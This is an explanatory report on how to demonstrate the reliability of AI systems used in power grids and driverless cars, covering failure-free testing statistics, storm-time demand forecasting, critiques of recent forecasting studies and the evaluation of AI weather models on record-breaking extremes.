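Grid planners in much of North America aim to have enough generating capacity that a shortage occurs on no more than one day in ten years, on average. They estimate this by simulating many possible years of weather and equipment breakdowns. The criterion counts days, so a one-hour shortage of 100 MW is treated the same as a 12-hour shortage of 5,000 MW. Some planners instead interpret it as 24 hours of shortage in ten years. If a typical shortage lasts three hours, that interpretation allows eight shortages in a decade instead of one.

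One event in ten years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, slightly too frequent even for SIL 1. The comparison is only rough, because the planners' criterion applies to a whole grid and a SIL applies to one protective function. Still, a safety engineer would consider the forecaster's target of one failing day in ten years modest.

### How many failure-free trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through one trial is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the system has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that its failure rate is below 1%. The chance drops to 5% after 299 trials.

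Engineers often set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so about 3/p trials are needed.

For such a result, "95% confidence" means that if the true failure probability were p or worse, a run this long without failures would occur at most 5% of the time. The chance that the true failure probability is below p also depends on what engineers had reason to believe before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

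Confidence of 99% requires about 4.6/p trials, while 50% requires only about 0.7/p. Failures also lengthen the test. A single failure raises the total for 95% confidence to about 4.7/p.

The trials also have to be representative of real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and that engineers had no method for converting a result from one environment to another.

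### A controller, a forecaster and four storms

An AI controller that continuously adjusts a large battery might be required to fail less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, the upper limit of SIL 1. Showing that it meets this limit would take about 300,000 hours of operation without a failure, or 34 years. At the upper limit of SIL 4, the same calculation gives 34,000 years. A utility could run 100 identical controllers at once and reach 300,000 hours in 125 days, but a test from April to August would not include winter conditions.

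The forecaster's target of one failing day in ten years is a probability of 1 in 3,650 per day. Showing that it meets this target takes about 10,950 days without a failure, or 30 years. Counting hours instead of days would not shorten the test, because there would be 24 times as many trials but the target probability for each would be 24 times smaller. The forecaster's two years without a failure show only that it fails on no more than about 1.5 days a year in similar weather, which is 15 times its target.

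Even 30 years may be too short, because days are not independent. A cold spell can last most of a week, and a model that fails on the first day of one will probably fail on the next. If failures come in runs of five days, 30 years without a failure show only that the rate is below one run per ten years, which could still mean five failing days in a decade. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, handle this by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another.

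Reliability in storms is harder still to show, because severe storms are rare. Suppose the forecaster has handled four severe winter storms in ten years without failing. The 3/p rule is too rough for so few storms, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%, on the failure probability per storm. A model that failed in half of all severe storms would have a 6% chance of handling four without failing, so four storms without a failure don't rule out such a model. To show a failure probability below 10% per storm, the forecaster would need 29 storms without a failure, which at this pace would take more than 70 years.

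The storm calculation also shows why the testing takes about 30 years. If every failure happens in a storm, and there are four storms in ten years, the target of one failing day in ten years requires a failure probability below 25% per storm. Showing that takes 11 storms without a failure, or about 28 years, because the thousands of ordinary days in between add almost no evidence.

### The limits described in 1993

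Targets for aircraft and trains are far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini list a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for airliners and 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor on urban trains. They do not think these limits are absurd, because even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They worry that nobody can show by testing that software meets such a target.

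Their main calculation is for an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing. The observer should then give it even odds of running for as long again before its first failure. To give it even odds of running for a billion more hours without failing, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time between failures less than quadrupled. Testing first finds the faults that cause failures often, while the rarer ones remain undetected. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce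 a new fault, which only more testing would reveal.

A developer's good track record is limited evidence that its next system will be reliable enough. If a method has produced eight successful systems out of eight, and there is no other evidence about it, the ninth has an estimated 90% chance of success. That is not enough to justify trusting a system that must fail no more than once in a billion hours.

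Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testing a single unit would take 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years.

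According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the standard that defines SILs, highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The forecaster's target may still be feasible despite these results. Butler and Finelli call anything between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ failures per hour "moderate" reliability, and the forecaster's 10⁻⁵ is in the middle of that range. They also describe an exception for systems that run slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If the flight system needed only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing would shrink to 1.3 years.

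The forecaster is one such system. At a tenth of a second each, a computer could produce 10,950 daily forecasts in about 18 minutes, but engineers don't have 10,950 days of suitable data to test them on. To score a forecast, they need to know the true demand, and records from 30 years ago come from a grid with hardly any heat pumps or large data centers. Simulated days could fill part of the gap if they are realistic enough.

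### Using prior evidence to shorten the test

Engineers usually have some opinion of a system before they test it. They may have inspected its design, tested its parts or seen similar products in use. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results. It starts from a "prior," a statement of how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it as the results come in.

When the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and an engineer who picks a mathematically convenient one may make the result too optimistic without noticing. To avoid this, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a conservative form of Bayesian inference. The engineer states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this goal." The calculation then uses whichever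 prior consistent with that statement gives the least favorable result.

Zhao and colleagues applied the conservative method to driverless cars, asking how many miles without a death would show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Ordinary statistics gives 275 million miles. The conservative method gives 69 million if engineers are already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they are 10% confident.

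The same formula gives similar proportions for the forecaster. Its 30 years of testing fall to about seven and a half with 90% prior confidence that it is 100 times better than its target, and rise to 52 with 10% confidence.

The saving is real, but it requires being 90% sure that the system is one hundred times better than the target, which means one failing day in 1,000 years. It is hard to imagine what would justify that confidence in a neural network trained on ten winters. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, though the confidence would then rest mostly on the backup.

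The conservative method can also require much more testing than ordinary statistics when failures occur. In one example, Zhao and colleagues assume that the cars have been involved in 43 deaths and calculate how many miles would show that they are 20% safer than human drivers. Ordinary statistics gives about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method gives 79 billion, even with the 90% prior.

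Software updates also weaken the evidence. Suppose one version of a car has driven its 69 million miles without a death and the company then releases another. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version needed. The same figures apply to moving an unchanged car to a new city. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also calls for some road testing of every software version. If a vendor updates a demand forecaster every week, the version in use never has more than seven days of record, so the utility has to rely on its confidence that each update made nothing worse.

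Littlewood and Strigini accept the logic of combining evidence but expect only a modest improvement from it. In their example, a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but it has been tested for only 1,000. So short a test hardly changes the engineer's confidence, so the engineer must be almost that confident before it begins. The two positions are compatible because prior evidence can make a test several times shorter, which is useful when the test would take 30 years and almost useless when it would take a million years.

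### Driverless cars as a test of scale

Attempts to show that an AI system is reliable by using it are best documented for driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3, the factor for 95% confidence, by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

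That figure applies only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years, to measure a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers' injury rate. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

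Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or roughly 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. By the same comparison, they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

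This is strong evidence about injuries, because there were enough crashes to compare. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, even though the mileage is almost exactly RAND's figure of 275 million. Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, while RAND's miles had to be free of deaths and driven by one unchanging system. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's constantly changing software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the total (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

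The record also covers only certain conditions. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers leaves out freeways, and the cities where it operates get almost no snow. Before releasing a new version, Waymo uses a separate safety case, not this comparison, to decide whether the version is safe enough.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Another, in San Francisco, tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Six days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had done the same in May after similar incidents, made corrections and gradually resumed service from late July. Sataua reports that, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and no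 vehicles collided in the latest incidents.

### Why a good average can hide a rare failure

The crash statistics and the suspension are consistent, because a rare condition has little effect on an average. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, of which 10,000 are near freeway construction. On ordinary roads the cars make one dangerous error per million miles, or about 100 in all. Near construction they make one every 1,000 miles, which adds 10. The average rises only from 1.0 to 1.1 errors per million miles, even though the cars make dangerous errors 1,000 times as often near construction.

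The two records also cover different events. A crash count leaves out a car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody, even if the maneuver was dangerous.

A larger fleet does not necessarily produce more independent evidence about such conditions. The three cars on Route 101 presumably shared most of their software, so what misled one could easily mislead the others. Similarly, if ten utilities use the same demand-forecasting model during one cold spell, they have tested it in only one cold spell.

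The forecaster could also fail in two of four storms over ten years and, if it failed on no other day, still be right on 99.95% of days. A utility can guard against this by writing two limits into the contract: no more than one failing day in ten years overall, and a failure probability below 25% in each severe storm. The vendor would have to report how many storms the evidence includes. Showing with 95% confidence that the forecaster meets the storm limit would take at least 11 storms without a failure, and most utilities will not have that many in their own recent records.

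## Testing electricity demand forecasts on storms and heat waves

Because most utilities have few severe storms on record, they need to learn as much as possible from each one. Demand forecasting is a good test of how AI performs in severe weather, because grid operators have used neural networks for it for years and find out within a day how wrong each forecast was. Tongxin Zheng of ISO New England, which runs that region's grid, calls demand forecasting the most successful application of AI in grid operations.

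### How PJM makes and uses its forecast

PJM runs the largest US grid, which covers 13 states and has a peak demand of about 165,000 MW, more than three times that of the invented grid. Training slides from PJM (2020) list the inputs to its forecast: time of day, season, holidays, expected weather (temperature, cloud, wind and humidity), recent demand, demand on similar past days, and the likely output of customers' solar panels. Slides from PJM (2023) describe eight forecasting models, which look seven days ahead and update every hour. Some are neural networks, and others search the records for days that resemble the coming one. PJM's *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture* states that even the basic model for an average day is a neural network.

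Control-room staff then use experience and judgment to change the forecasts for the current day and the next. Holidays are one reason they need to. Elizabeth Anastasio, a PJM meteorologist, says Thanksgiving "is like no other day of the year," and a model gets only one new example of it each year.

PJM uses the demand forecast to decide which power plants to start for the next day and how much each should produce. It also uses the forecast to decide whether plant and line owners can take equipment out of service for repairs. If the forecast is too low, PJM schedules too few plants and may also let others shut down for maintenance.

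Operators add reserve on top of the forecast. AEMO, the Australian market operator, met five other system operators in September 2024 and found that most were exploring machine learning for forecasting and for setting reserves. Machine learning could make reserves larger on uncertain days. But if a model learns how much reserve to hold from past forecast errors, and those errors all come from mild winters, the reserve will be too small on the first severe night.

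Temperature affects demand most in summer. On hot weekdays, PJM's demand rises by about 2,600 MW for each degree Fahrenheit. On the invented grid, which is a third of the size, the increase would be nearly 900 MW. A weather forecast about 2°C (3.6°F) too cool could therefore use up that grid's entire 3,000 MW reserve, even if the demand model were perfect.

### How a good average can hide five failures

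Suppose two models forecast each day's peak demand for a year. Model A is off by 2% on 360 days and by 20% on the other five. Model B is off by 3% every day.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.25% | 3% |
| Root-mean-square error | 3.07% | 3% |
| Days with an error above 6% | 5 | 0 |

A buyer who compared average errors would choose Model A. But if its five bad days were the coldest of the year, when demand is 50,000 MW, and its forecasts were too low, it would predict only 40,000 MW on each of them. That 10,000 MW shortfall is more than three times the reserve, which is 6% of peak demand, or 3,000 MW. Model A would then fail on five days in one year, while the target is one failing day in ten years.

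Root-mean-square error squares each error before averaging, so large errors count more. The two models still come out almost equal on this measure, because Model A's small advantage on 360 days nearly offsets its much larger errors on the other five. Neither measure shows whether a forecast was too high or too low.

A utility can avoid this problem by publishing more detail. A monthly operations report from PJM (2023) gives the average error for all hours and for peak hours separately. It also plots the error at each day's peak, showing whether the forecast was too high or too low. A buyer could ask a vendor for the same chart, covering every severe day in the test period.

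### Forecast errors in Winter Storms Uri and Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott reached the eastern United States on December 23, 2022, just before the Christmas weekend. Temperatures in PJM's area fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours. The next-largest comparable drop in PJM's operating records, which go back to 2014, was 22°F (Fitzpatrick, 2023). Models that learn from past days, or search for similar ones, therefore had few relevant examples to use.

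At 5:45 that morning, PJM predicted that demand would be 119,745 MW at 8 a.m. the next day. The forecast was 8.62% too low, according to slides by the energy economist Paul Sotkiewicz. That implies actual demand was about 131,000 MW, roughly 11,000 MW more than forecast. The same percentage error at the invented grid's peak would be about 4,300 MW, well above its reserve.

This forecast used AI, since PJM's models include neural networks. But operators also adjust the next day's forecast by hand, so the 8.62% error reflects both the models and the adjustments. A record of the models' original output would show whether the adjustments helped.

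PJM had planned cautiously for December 23, forecasting demand of 126,968 MW and calling on more than 155,750 MW of capacity (PJM, 2023). That margin would have covered an 11,000 MW forecast error if the plants had run, but many did not. Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* quotes a PJM manager who called the outages "unacceptably high." PJM declared an emergency but did not have to cut off customers. It also met its goal for NERC's limit on imbalances between supply and demand in every month of 2022, including December, so that measure alone would not have revealed the bad forecast.

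Grid operators farther south did cut off customers, shedding more than 5,400 MW of demand in total. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) found that 90,500 MW of generating capacity was unexpectedly unavailable at the worst moment, many times PJM's forecast error. Forecasting was still a recurring weakness. Demand had also exceeded forecasts in some areas during earlier cold spells, according to FERC staff cited by Utility Dive. The American Public Power Association lists load forecasting among the themes the Elliott investigators had seen in previous inquiries.

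Winter Storm Uri, in February 2021, was far more destructive. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and estimates of deaths range from over 200 to over 800. *Optimized SVR Framework for Electric Load Forecasting* (2025) cites a study which found that peak demand that winter exceeded ERCOT's extreme planning scenario by 15,000 MW, or 22%. The study estimated a chance of just under one in five that temperatures would push demand above ERCOT's extreme scenarios.

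The 15,000 MW gap is little evidence about AI, because it involves a seasonal planning scenario rather than a day-ahead forecast. It is also unclear what part machine learning plays in ERCOT's main demand forecast. ERCOT's 2025 review does not list forecasting total demand among the current uses of machine learning. It lists as only a possible use a tool that would warn operators of weather in which forecasts are likely to be wrong.

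The official inquiry into Winter Storm Uri attributed the power plant outages to equipment unprepared for cold and to problems with the natural gas supply. Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026) treat Uri mainly as a forecasting failure. In *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, they write that operators scheduled too little reserve because statistical forecasts had underestimated demand. A better forecast would have given operators more warning, but it could not have returned frozen plants to service.

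A cold spell in late January 2026 pushed PJM's evening demand to 134,000 MW, according to Enverus, which sells data and forecasts to energy traders. Enverus concludes that forecast accuracy was decisive that week, but it has a commercial interest in saying so, and its account can't replace an official inquiry.

### Three studies from 2026

Researchers have proposed several AI models specifically for extreme conditions, and their published results look much better than the record from Elliott.

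*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (Debnath and Mia, 2026) describes a neural network that produces a prediction interval as well as a single figure. The network makes each forecast 100 times with small random changes to its internal calculations, and the interval widens when the results disagree. In tests on five US and European grids, its 90% intervals contained actual demand 89.6% of the time in heat waves and 90.1% of the time in cold snaps. Debnath and Mia report 88.9% for Winter Storm Uri, compared with 58.3% for a standard network.

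Abubakkar and colleagues combined two neural networks to forecast electricity demand in Texas. During training, they penalized forecasts that strayed too far from the known relationship between temperature and demand, or that changed too sharply from one hour to the next. The average error was 1.18% over 2024 and 2025, and 2.07% in 142 "extreme events." Removing the penalties raised the root-mean-square error in those events from 1,587 MW to 1,861 MW.

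In *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026) designed a method for conditions with few past examples. It gives the most weight to past days that resemble the day being forecast. They report a 22% lower mean squared error than the best competing method, but their results table shows gains of only about 4% on one dataset and 9% on the other, and rounding cannot account for the difference.

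| | Debnath and Mia | Abubakkar and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Five grids, 2015–2023 | Texas, 2018–2025 | PJM, eight years; another utility, 1985–1992 |
| Forecast period | Next day to next week | Next hour | Next 24 hours |
| Training years | 2015–2020 | 2018–2022 | Not stated |
| Test years | 2022–2023 | 2024–2025 | Not stated |
| Definition of extreme | At least three days in a row in the hottest or coldest 5% for the month | Demand far from the median of a one-month window | Daily demand curve very different from those of the seven days before and after |

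### What the studies count as extreme

Debnath and Mia define extremes by temperature, but their threshold is low enough that between 6.2% and 9.8% of the test hours qualify, equivalent to about 23 to 36 days a year. They also set the threshold separately for each month, so an unusually warm week in April can count as a heat wave even if few people turn on their air conditioning. Good coverage over all these days is weak evidence of good coverage on the one or two days a year when the reserve might run out.

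The other two studies define extremes by unusual demand, regardless of the weather. Their rules can flag a public holiday, when demand is low and the reserve is not at risk. They can also miss dangerous days. For example, Hu and colleagues' rule might not flag a day in the middle of a three-week heat wave, because demand that day is similar to demand in the week before and the week after.

The 142 events in the Texas study also amount to fewer than 142 independent tests, because the rule flags individual hourly readings and one long cold snap could account for dozens of them. If the readings came from six spells of bad weather, the study would contain about six independent tests.

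The definition of an extreme event can even make a model appear more accurate in extreme conditions than in ordinary ones. Abubakkar and colleagues also list an earlier model with an average error of 1.41% overall but 1.30% in extreme events, which were defined differently. They warn that the two sets of events are not comparable. When a model appears more accurate in extreme conditions, its test probably left out the hours that matter most.

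### Whether the models had already seen the storm

The Uri result, the most striking number in these studies, is weak evidence. Debnath and Mia describe the storm as part of their test data, but Uri struck in February 2021 and their test period is 2022 to 2023. According to their timetable, they used the first half of 2021 to adjust the width of the intervals and decide when to stop training. Either data from the storm influenced the model before the test, or the timetable is wrong.

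The demand data for Uri are also a problem, because ERCOT cut off 20,000 MW of customer demand. The recorded figures show how much power people received, which was much less than they wanted. A forecast interval could have contained the recorded figure and still been far too low for scheduling plants. Debnath and Mia do not describe any correction for this. They also remove readings more than three standard deviations from the week's median, intending to catch metering errors and keep genuine extremes, but a sudden surge in demand could look like an error.

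The comparison with 58.3% overstates the new model's advantage. The standard network produces a single figure and no interval of its own, so its poor coverage is unsurprising. A fairer comparison is with an established method for adding intervals to an existing model. Averaged over the five grids, that method covered 88.7% of outcomes in heat waves and 89.1% in cold snaps, within one percentage point of the new model's coverage.

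The Texas study openly included Uri in its training data. That is reasonable for a model meant for real use, since a utility would want it to learn from the worst storm on record. But the test years contained only milder cold spells, so the 2.07% error does not show how accurate the model would be in a storm worse than any in the training data.

The Texas model also forecasts only one hour ahead, so it can use the previous hour's demand, which already reflects most of the effect of the cold. An operator scheduling plants the day before doesn't have that information. The penalty on sharp jumps could also cause problems. It applies to hourly changes above about 4,800 MW, but actual demand changed by more than that in 0.5% of the training hours, or roughly 220 hours. Some of those changes may have been the surges that a forecaster needs to predict.

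Hu and colleagues keep a separate test set of extreme days, but they do not say whether days from the same cold spell can appear in both the training and test data. If Tuesday of a cold week were in the training data and Wednesday in the test set, Wednesday would be easy to predict with a method that looks for similar days.

### How to run a fair test

Engineers should choose the test events before they see any results, based on the weather rather than the model's errors or the shape of demand. For the invented grid, an event might be any period in which the temperature falls below −8°C, plus the day before and the day after. The extra days are included because forecasts often go wrong as the cold sets in, and buildings stay cold after it ends.

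Each event should then stay entirely out of training. If engineers randomly assign 80% of all hours to training, about 115 of the 144 hours in a six-day cold spell will end up there, and the test will only measure how well the model fills in the other 29 from the hours around them. The event should also stay out of the data used to tune the model, set the width of its intervals and decide when to stop training.

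Engineers can hold out an event for testing in two ways. They can train the model only on data from before the event, which reproduces what an operator would have had at the time but leaves little training data when the event is early in the record. They can also train it on all other years, including later ones, which uses more of the record. The second method can overstate the model's accuracy, because later years may include a similar storm or the effect of customers' new heat pumps. A vendor should report which method it used.

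The model should receive only the information that was available when operators had to schedule the plants. This includes the weather forecast issued that morning, with its errors, but not the temperatures recorded later. Debnath and Mia avoid using future temperatures, but they withhold too much by giving their model only past weather, so it can't account for a cold front that forecasters have already predicted. Hu and colleagues are closer to real practice with their PJM data, which include a temperature forecast for the next day.

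Engineers also need to correct the demand record by adding back what customers would have used if the operator had not cut them off or paid them to use less. PJM took five emergency actions to reduce demand in December 2022, so even a grid that avoids blackouts may need this correction. The corrected record is an estimate, so engineers should test forecasts against a high and a low version of it.

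The main score should be the number of events in which demand exceeded the forecast by more than the reserve. The largest shortfall in each event is also useful, because emergency purchases can cover a gap of 3,100 MW much more easily than one of 10,000 MW. Engineers can separately report forecasts that were too high, as a cost.

These scores mean little without a baseline. A simple one is demand on a similar past day, adjusted by a fixed number of megawatts for each degree of difference in temperature. Past days can contain information that a neural network misses. In *A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used similar past cases to correct models' forecasts for 31 buildings, which improved accuracy in 90 of 96 comparisons. Whole grids may behave differently, but there is little reason to pay for a model that can't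 beat a similar-day forecast in a storm.

Testers should also compare the new model with the forecast that operators used, after their adjustments, because that is the forecast it would replace. The invented results below show the largest shortfall, in megawatts, in four cold spells that engineers left out of the training data.

| Lowest temperature | New AI forecaster | Similar-day baseline | Operators' adjusted forecast |
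|---|---|---|---|
| −9°C | 1,400 | 2,300 | 1,900 |
| −12°C | 2,700 | 2,600 | 2,200 |
| −15°C | 3,800 | 2,900 | 2,700 |
| −18°C | 4,500 | 3,300 | 2,900 |

The new model is the most accurate at −9°C but the least accurate in the three colder spells, where its error twice exceeds the 3,000 MW reserve. The error in the operators' forecast never exceeds the reserve. A utility with these results might use the new model in ordinary weather but keep its existing method for nights colder than about −10°C.

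Four events are still very few. FERC and NERC count Winter Storm Elliott as the fifth event in 11 years in which cold-weather plant failures endangered the US grid, and those five did not all strike the same region. Scoring by event makes clear how little evidence there is, which scoring by hour obscures by counting thousands of data points that are not independent.

The few available test events become less informative with repeated use. If a vendor tries 20 versions of a model on the same four storms and sells the one that does best, that version's score partly reflects luck. The utility can prevent this by keeping one or two events secret and using them only once, to test the final version.

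A utility also has good reason not to leave storms out of training, because they are its most valuable training data. It can test a version of the model trained without them, then retrain on everything before use. The test score then applies to a slightly different model from the one in service. Retraining on more storms will usually help, but the utility would have no unused storms left to check whether it did.

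## Testing AI weather forecasts on record-breaking events

Even a perfect demand model can fail if its weather forecast is wrong by a couple of degrees. Operators also use wind forecasts to estimate wind farm output and storm forecasts to position repair crews. Some utilities, including Santee Cooper, are adopting AI weather models, and any weakness those models have in extreme weather would carry over into the utilities' forecasts.

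Researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about whether AI models are weak at forecasting record-breaking weather. In April, one group reported that a physics-based model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading AI models did. Three papers in October challenged or narrowed that conclusion. They scored the forecasts differently, and two tested a newer kind of AI model.

### Physics-based models, single AI forecasts and ensembles

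A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current weather and solves equations for how the atmosphere will change. Meteorologists widely consider HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the best such model. Each run produces one physically possible future.

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are AI models that also produce a single forecast. Each is a neural network trained on about 40 years of past weather to predict conditions a few hours ahead. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input. Developers usually train these networks to minimize average squared error or a similar measure, which pushes forecasts toward the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C. HRES would forecast something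 close to 36°C or 42°C, though possibly the wrong one.

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time. ECMWF runs its physics-based model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. If five of the 50 runs, called members, predict a temperature above 40°C, the forecast probability of that is 10%. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 is an AI ensemble with 64 members, trained to reproduce the range of possible outcomes and not just their average.

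In a physics-based ensemble, tiny differences between members grow very quickly, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found no such rapid growth in standard AI weather models in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, although larger differences grew much as they do in physics-based models. Lacking this effect may even make forecasts more accurate. A version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in one-hour steps came closer to reproducing the butterfly effect than the version that uses one-day steps, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. An AI ensemble may therefore be accurate without behaving like the atmosphere in every respect, so engineers have to compare its probabilities with past weather to check whether they are right.

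### The April study of broken records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) divided the world's land outside Antarctica into about 244,000 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They counted any 2020 reading beyond these limits as a record, which gave them 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

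These 162,751 records come from far fewer heat waves. A single heat wave covering 1,000 cells for three days, with two readings a day, could produce 6,000 records. Because each month has its own limit, an unusually mild January day in Siberia can also count as a heat record. Zhang and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the test with only the largest record in each cell and month, but one event could still produce records in many neighboring cells.

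Across all the 2020 data, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three AI models forecast wind more accurately at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking events, however, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days, the period grid operators need forecasts for when scheduling power plants. The overall scores barely reflect this advantage because only about one temperature reading in 1,100 was a heat record.

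The AI models generally forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's error on cold records was nearly constant regardless of the margin. The pattern was the same in 2018. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so agreement among several of them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

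### The forecaster's dilemma

The main comparison in the April study covers only the places and times where a record occurred, which can favor the wrong forecast. Suppose that out of 100 summer days, 2 reach 42°C and 98 reach 35°C. A forecaster who predicts 42°C every day is right on both record days but 7°C too high on all the others, for a mean squared error of 98 × 7² / 100, or 48.02. A forecaster who predicts 35°C every day misses both records but has a mean squared error of only 0.98. Someone who checked only the record days would choose the first forecaster, even though predicting 42°C every day doesn't help anyone decide when to start extra power plants.

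Sebastian Lerch and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), writing that if people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy." *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that choosing cases by their outcome makes even a well-calibrated forecast look too mild.

HRES forecasts extremes more often than the AI models do, which is an advantage in a test that ignores false alarms.

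The dilemma also makes it harder to interpret the finding that AI errors grow with the margin by which a record is broken. Suppose a day's high is equally likely to be 36, 37, 38, 39 or 40°C. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38°C. This forecast is too low by an average of 1.5°C on days above 38°C, and by 2°C on days above 39°C, so the error grows with the margin even for the best possible forecast. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of this argument to show that growing errors do not prove AI models have a ceiling, though the argument does not rule one out.

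Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the dilemma by comparing the models on cases in which HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate. This evidence is useful because false alarms count against a model, but it involves only one AI model and far fewer cases, and it leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to forecast.

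They also compared what share of the records each model predicted and what share of its warnings were correct. When HRES and GraphCast predicted the same share of records, a larger share of HRES's warnings were correct. The dilemma cannot explain that result, though the choice of reference data might.

### A score that counts misses and false alarms

A fairer score covers every day but considers only the part of the forecast that concerns extremes. The usual choice is the threshold-weighted CRPS, a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and let y be the temperature that occurred. The ordinary CRPS is

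CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the actual temperature was z or lower, and 0 if it was higher. At each temperature, the formula squares the gap between the forecast probability and what happened. It then adds up the results over all temperatures, so lower scores are better. The threshold-weighted version for heat uses the same formula but adds up only temperatures above a threshold t, such as the old record. For cold, it adds up only temperatures below the threshold.

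If the threshold in the 100-day example is 40°C, a forecast of 35°C on a day that reaches 42°C assigns no probability to temperatures above the threshold. The squared gap is 1 at every temperature from 40°C to 42°C, so the score is 2. A forecast of 42°C on a day that reaches only 35°C also scores 2. A miss and a false alarm of the same size therefore get the same score. A day scores 0 if the forecast and the actual temperature are both below 40°C.

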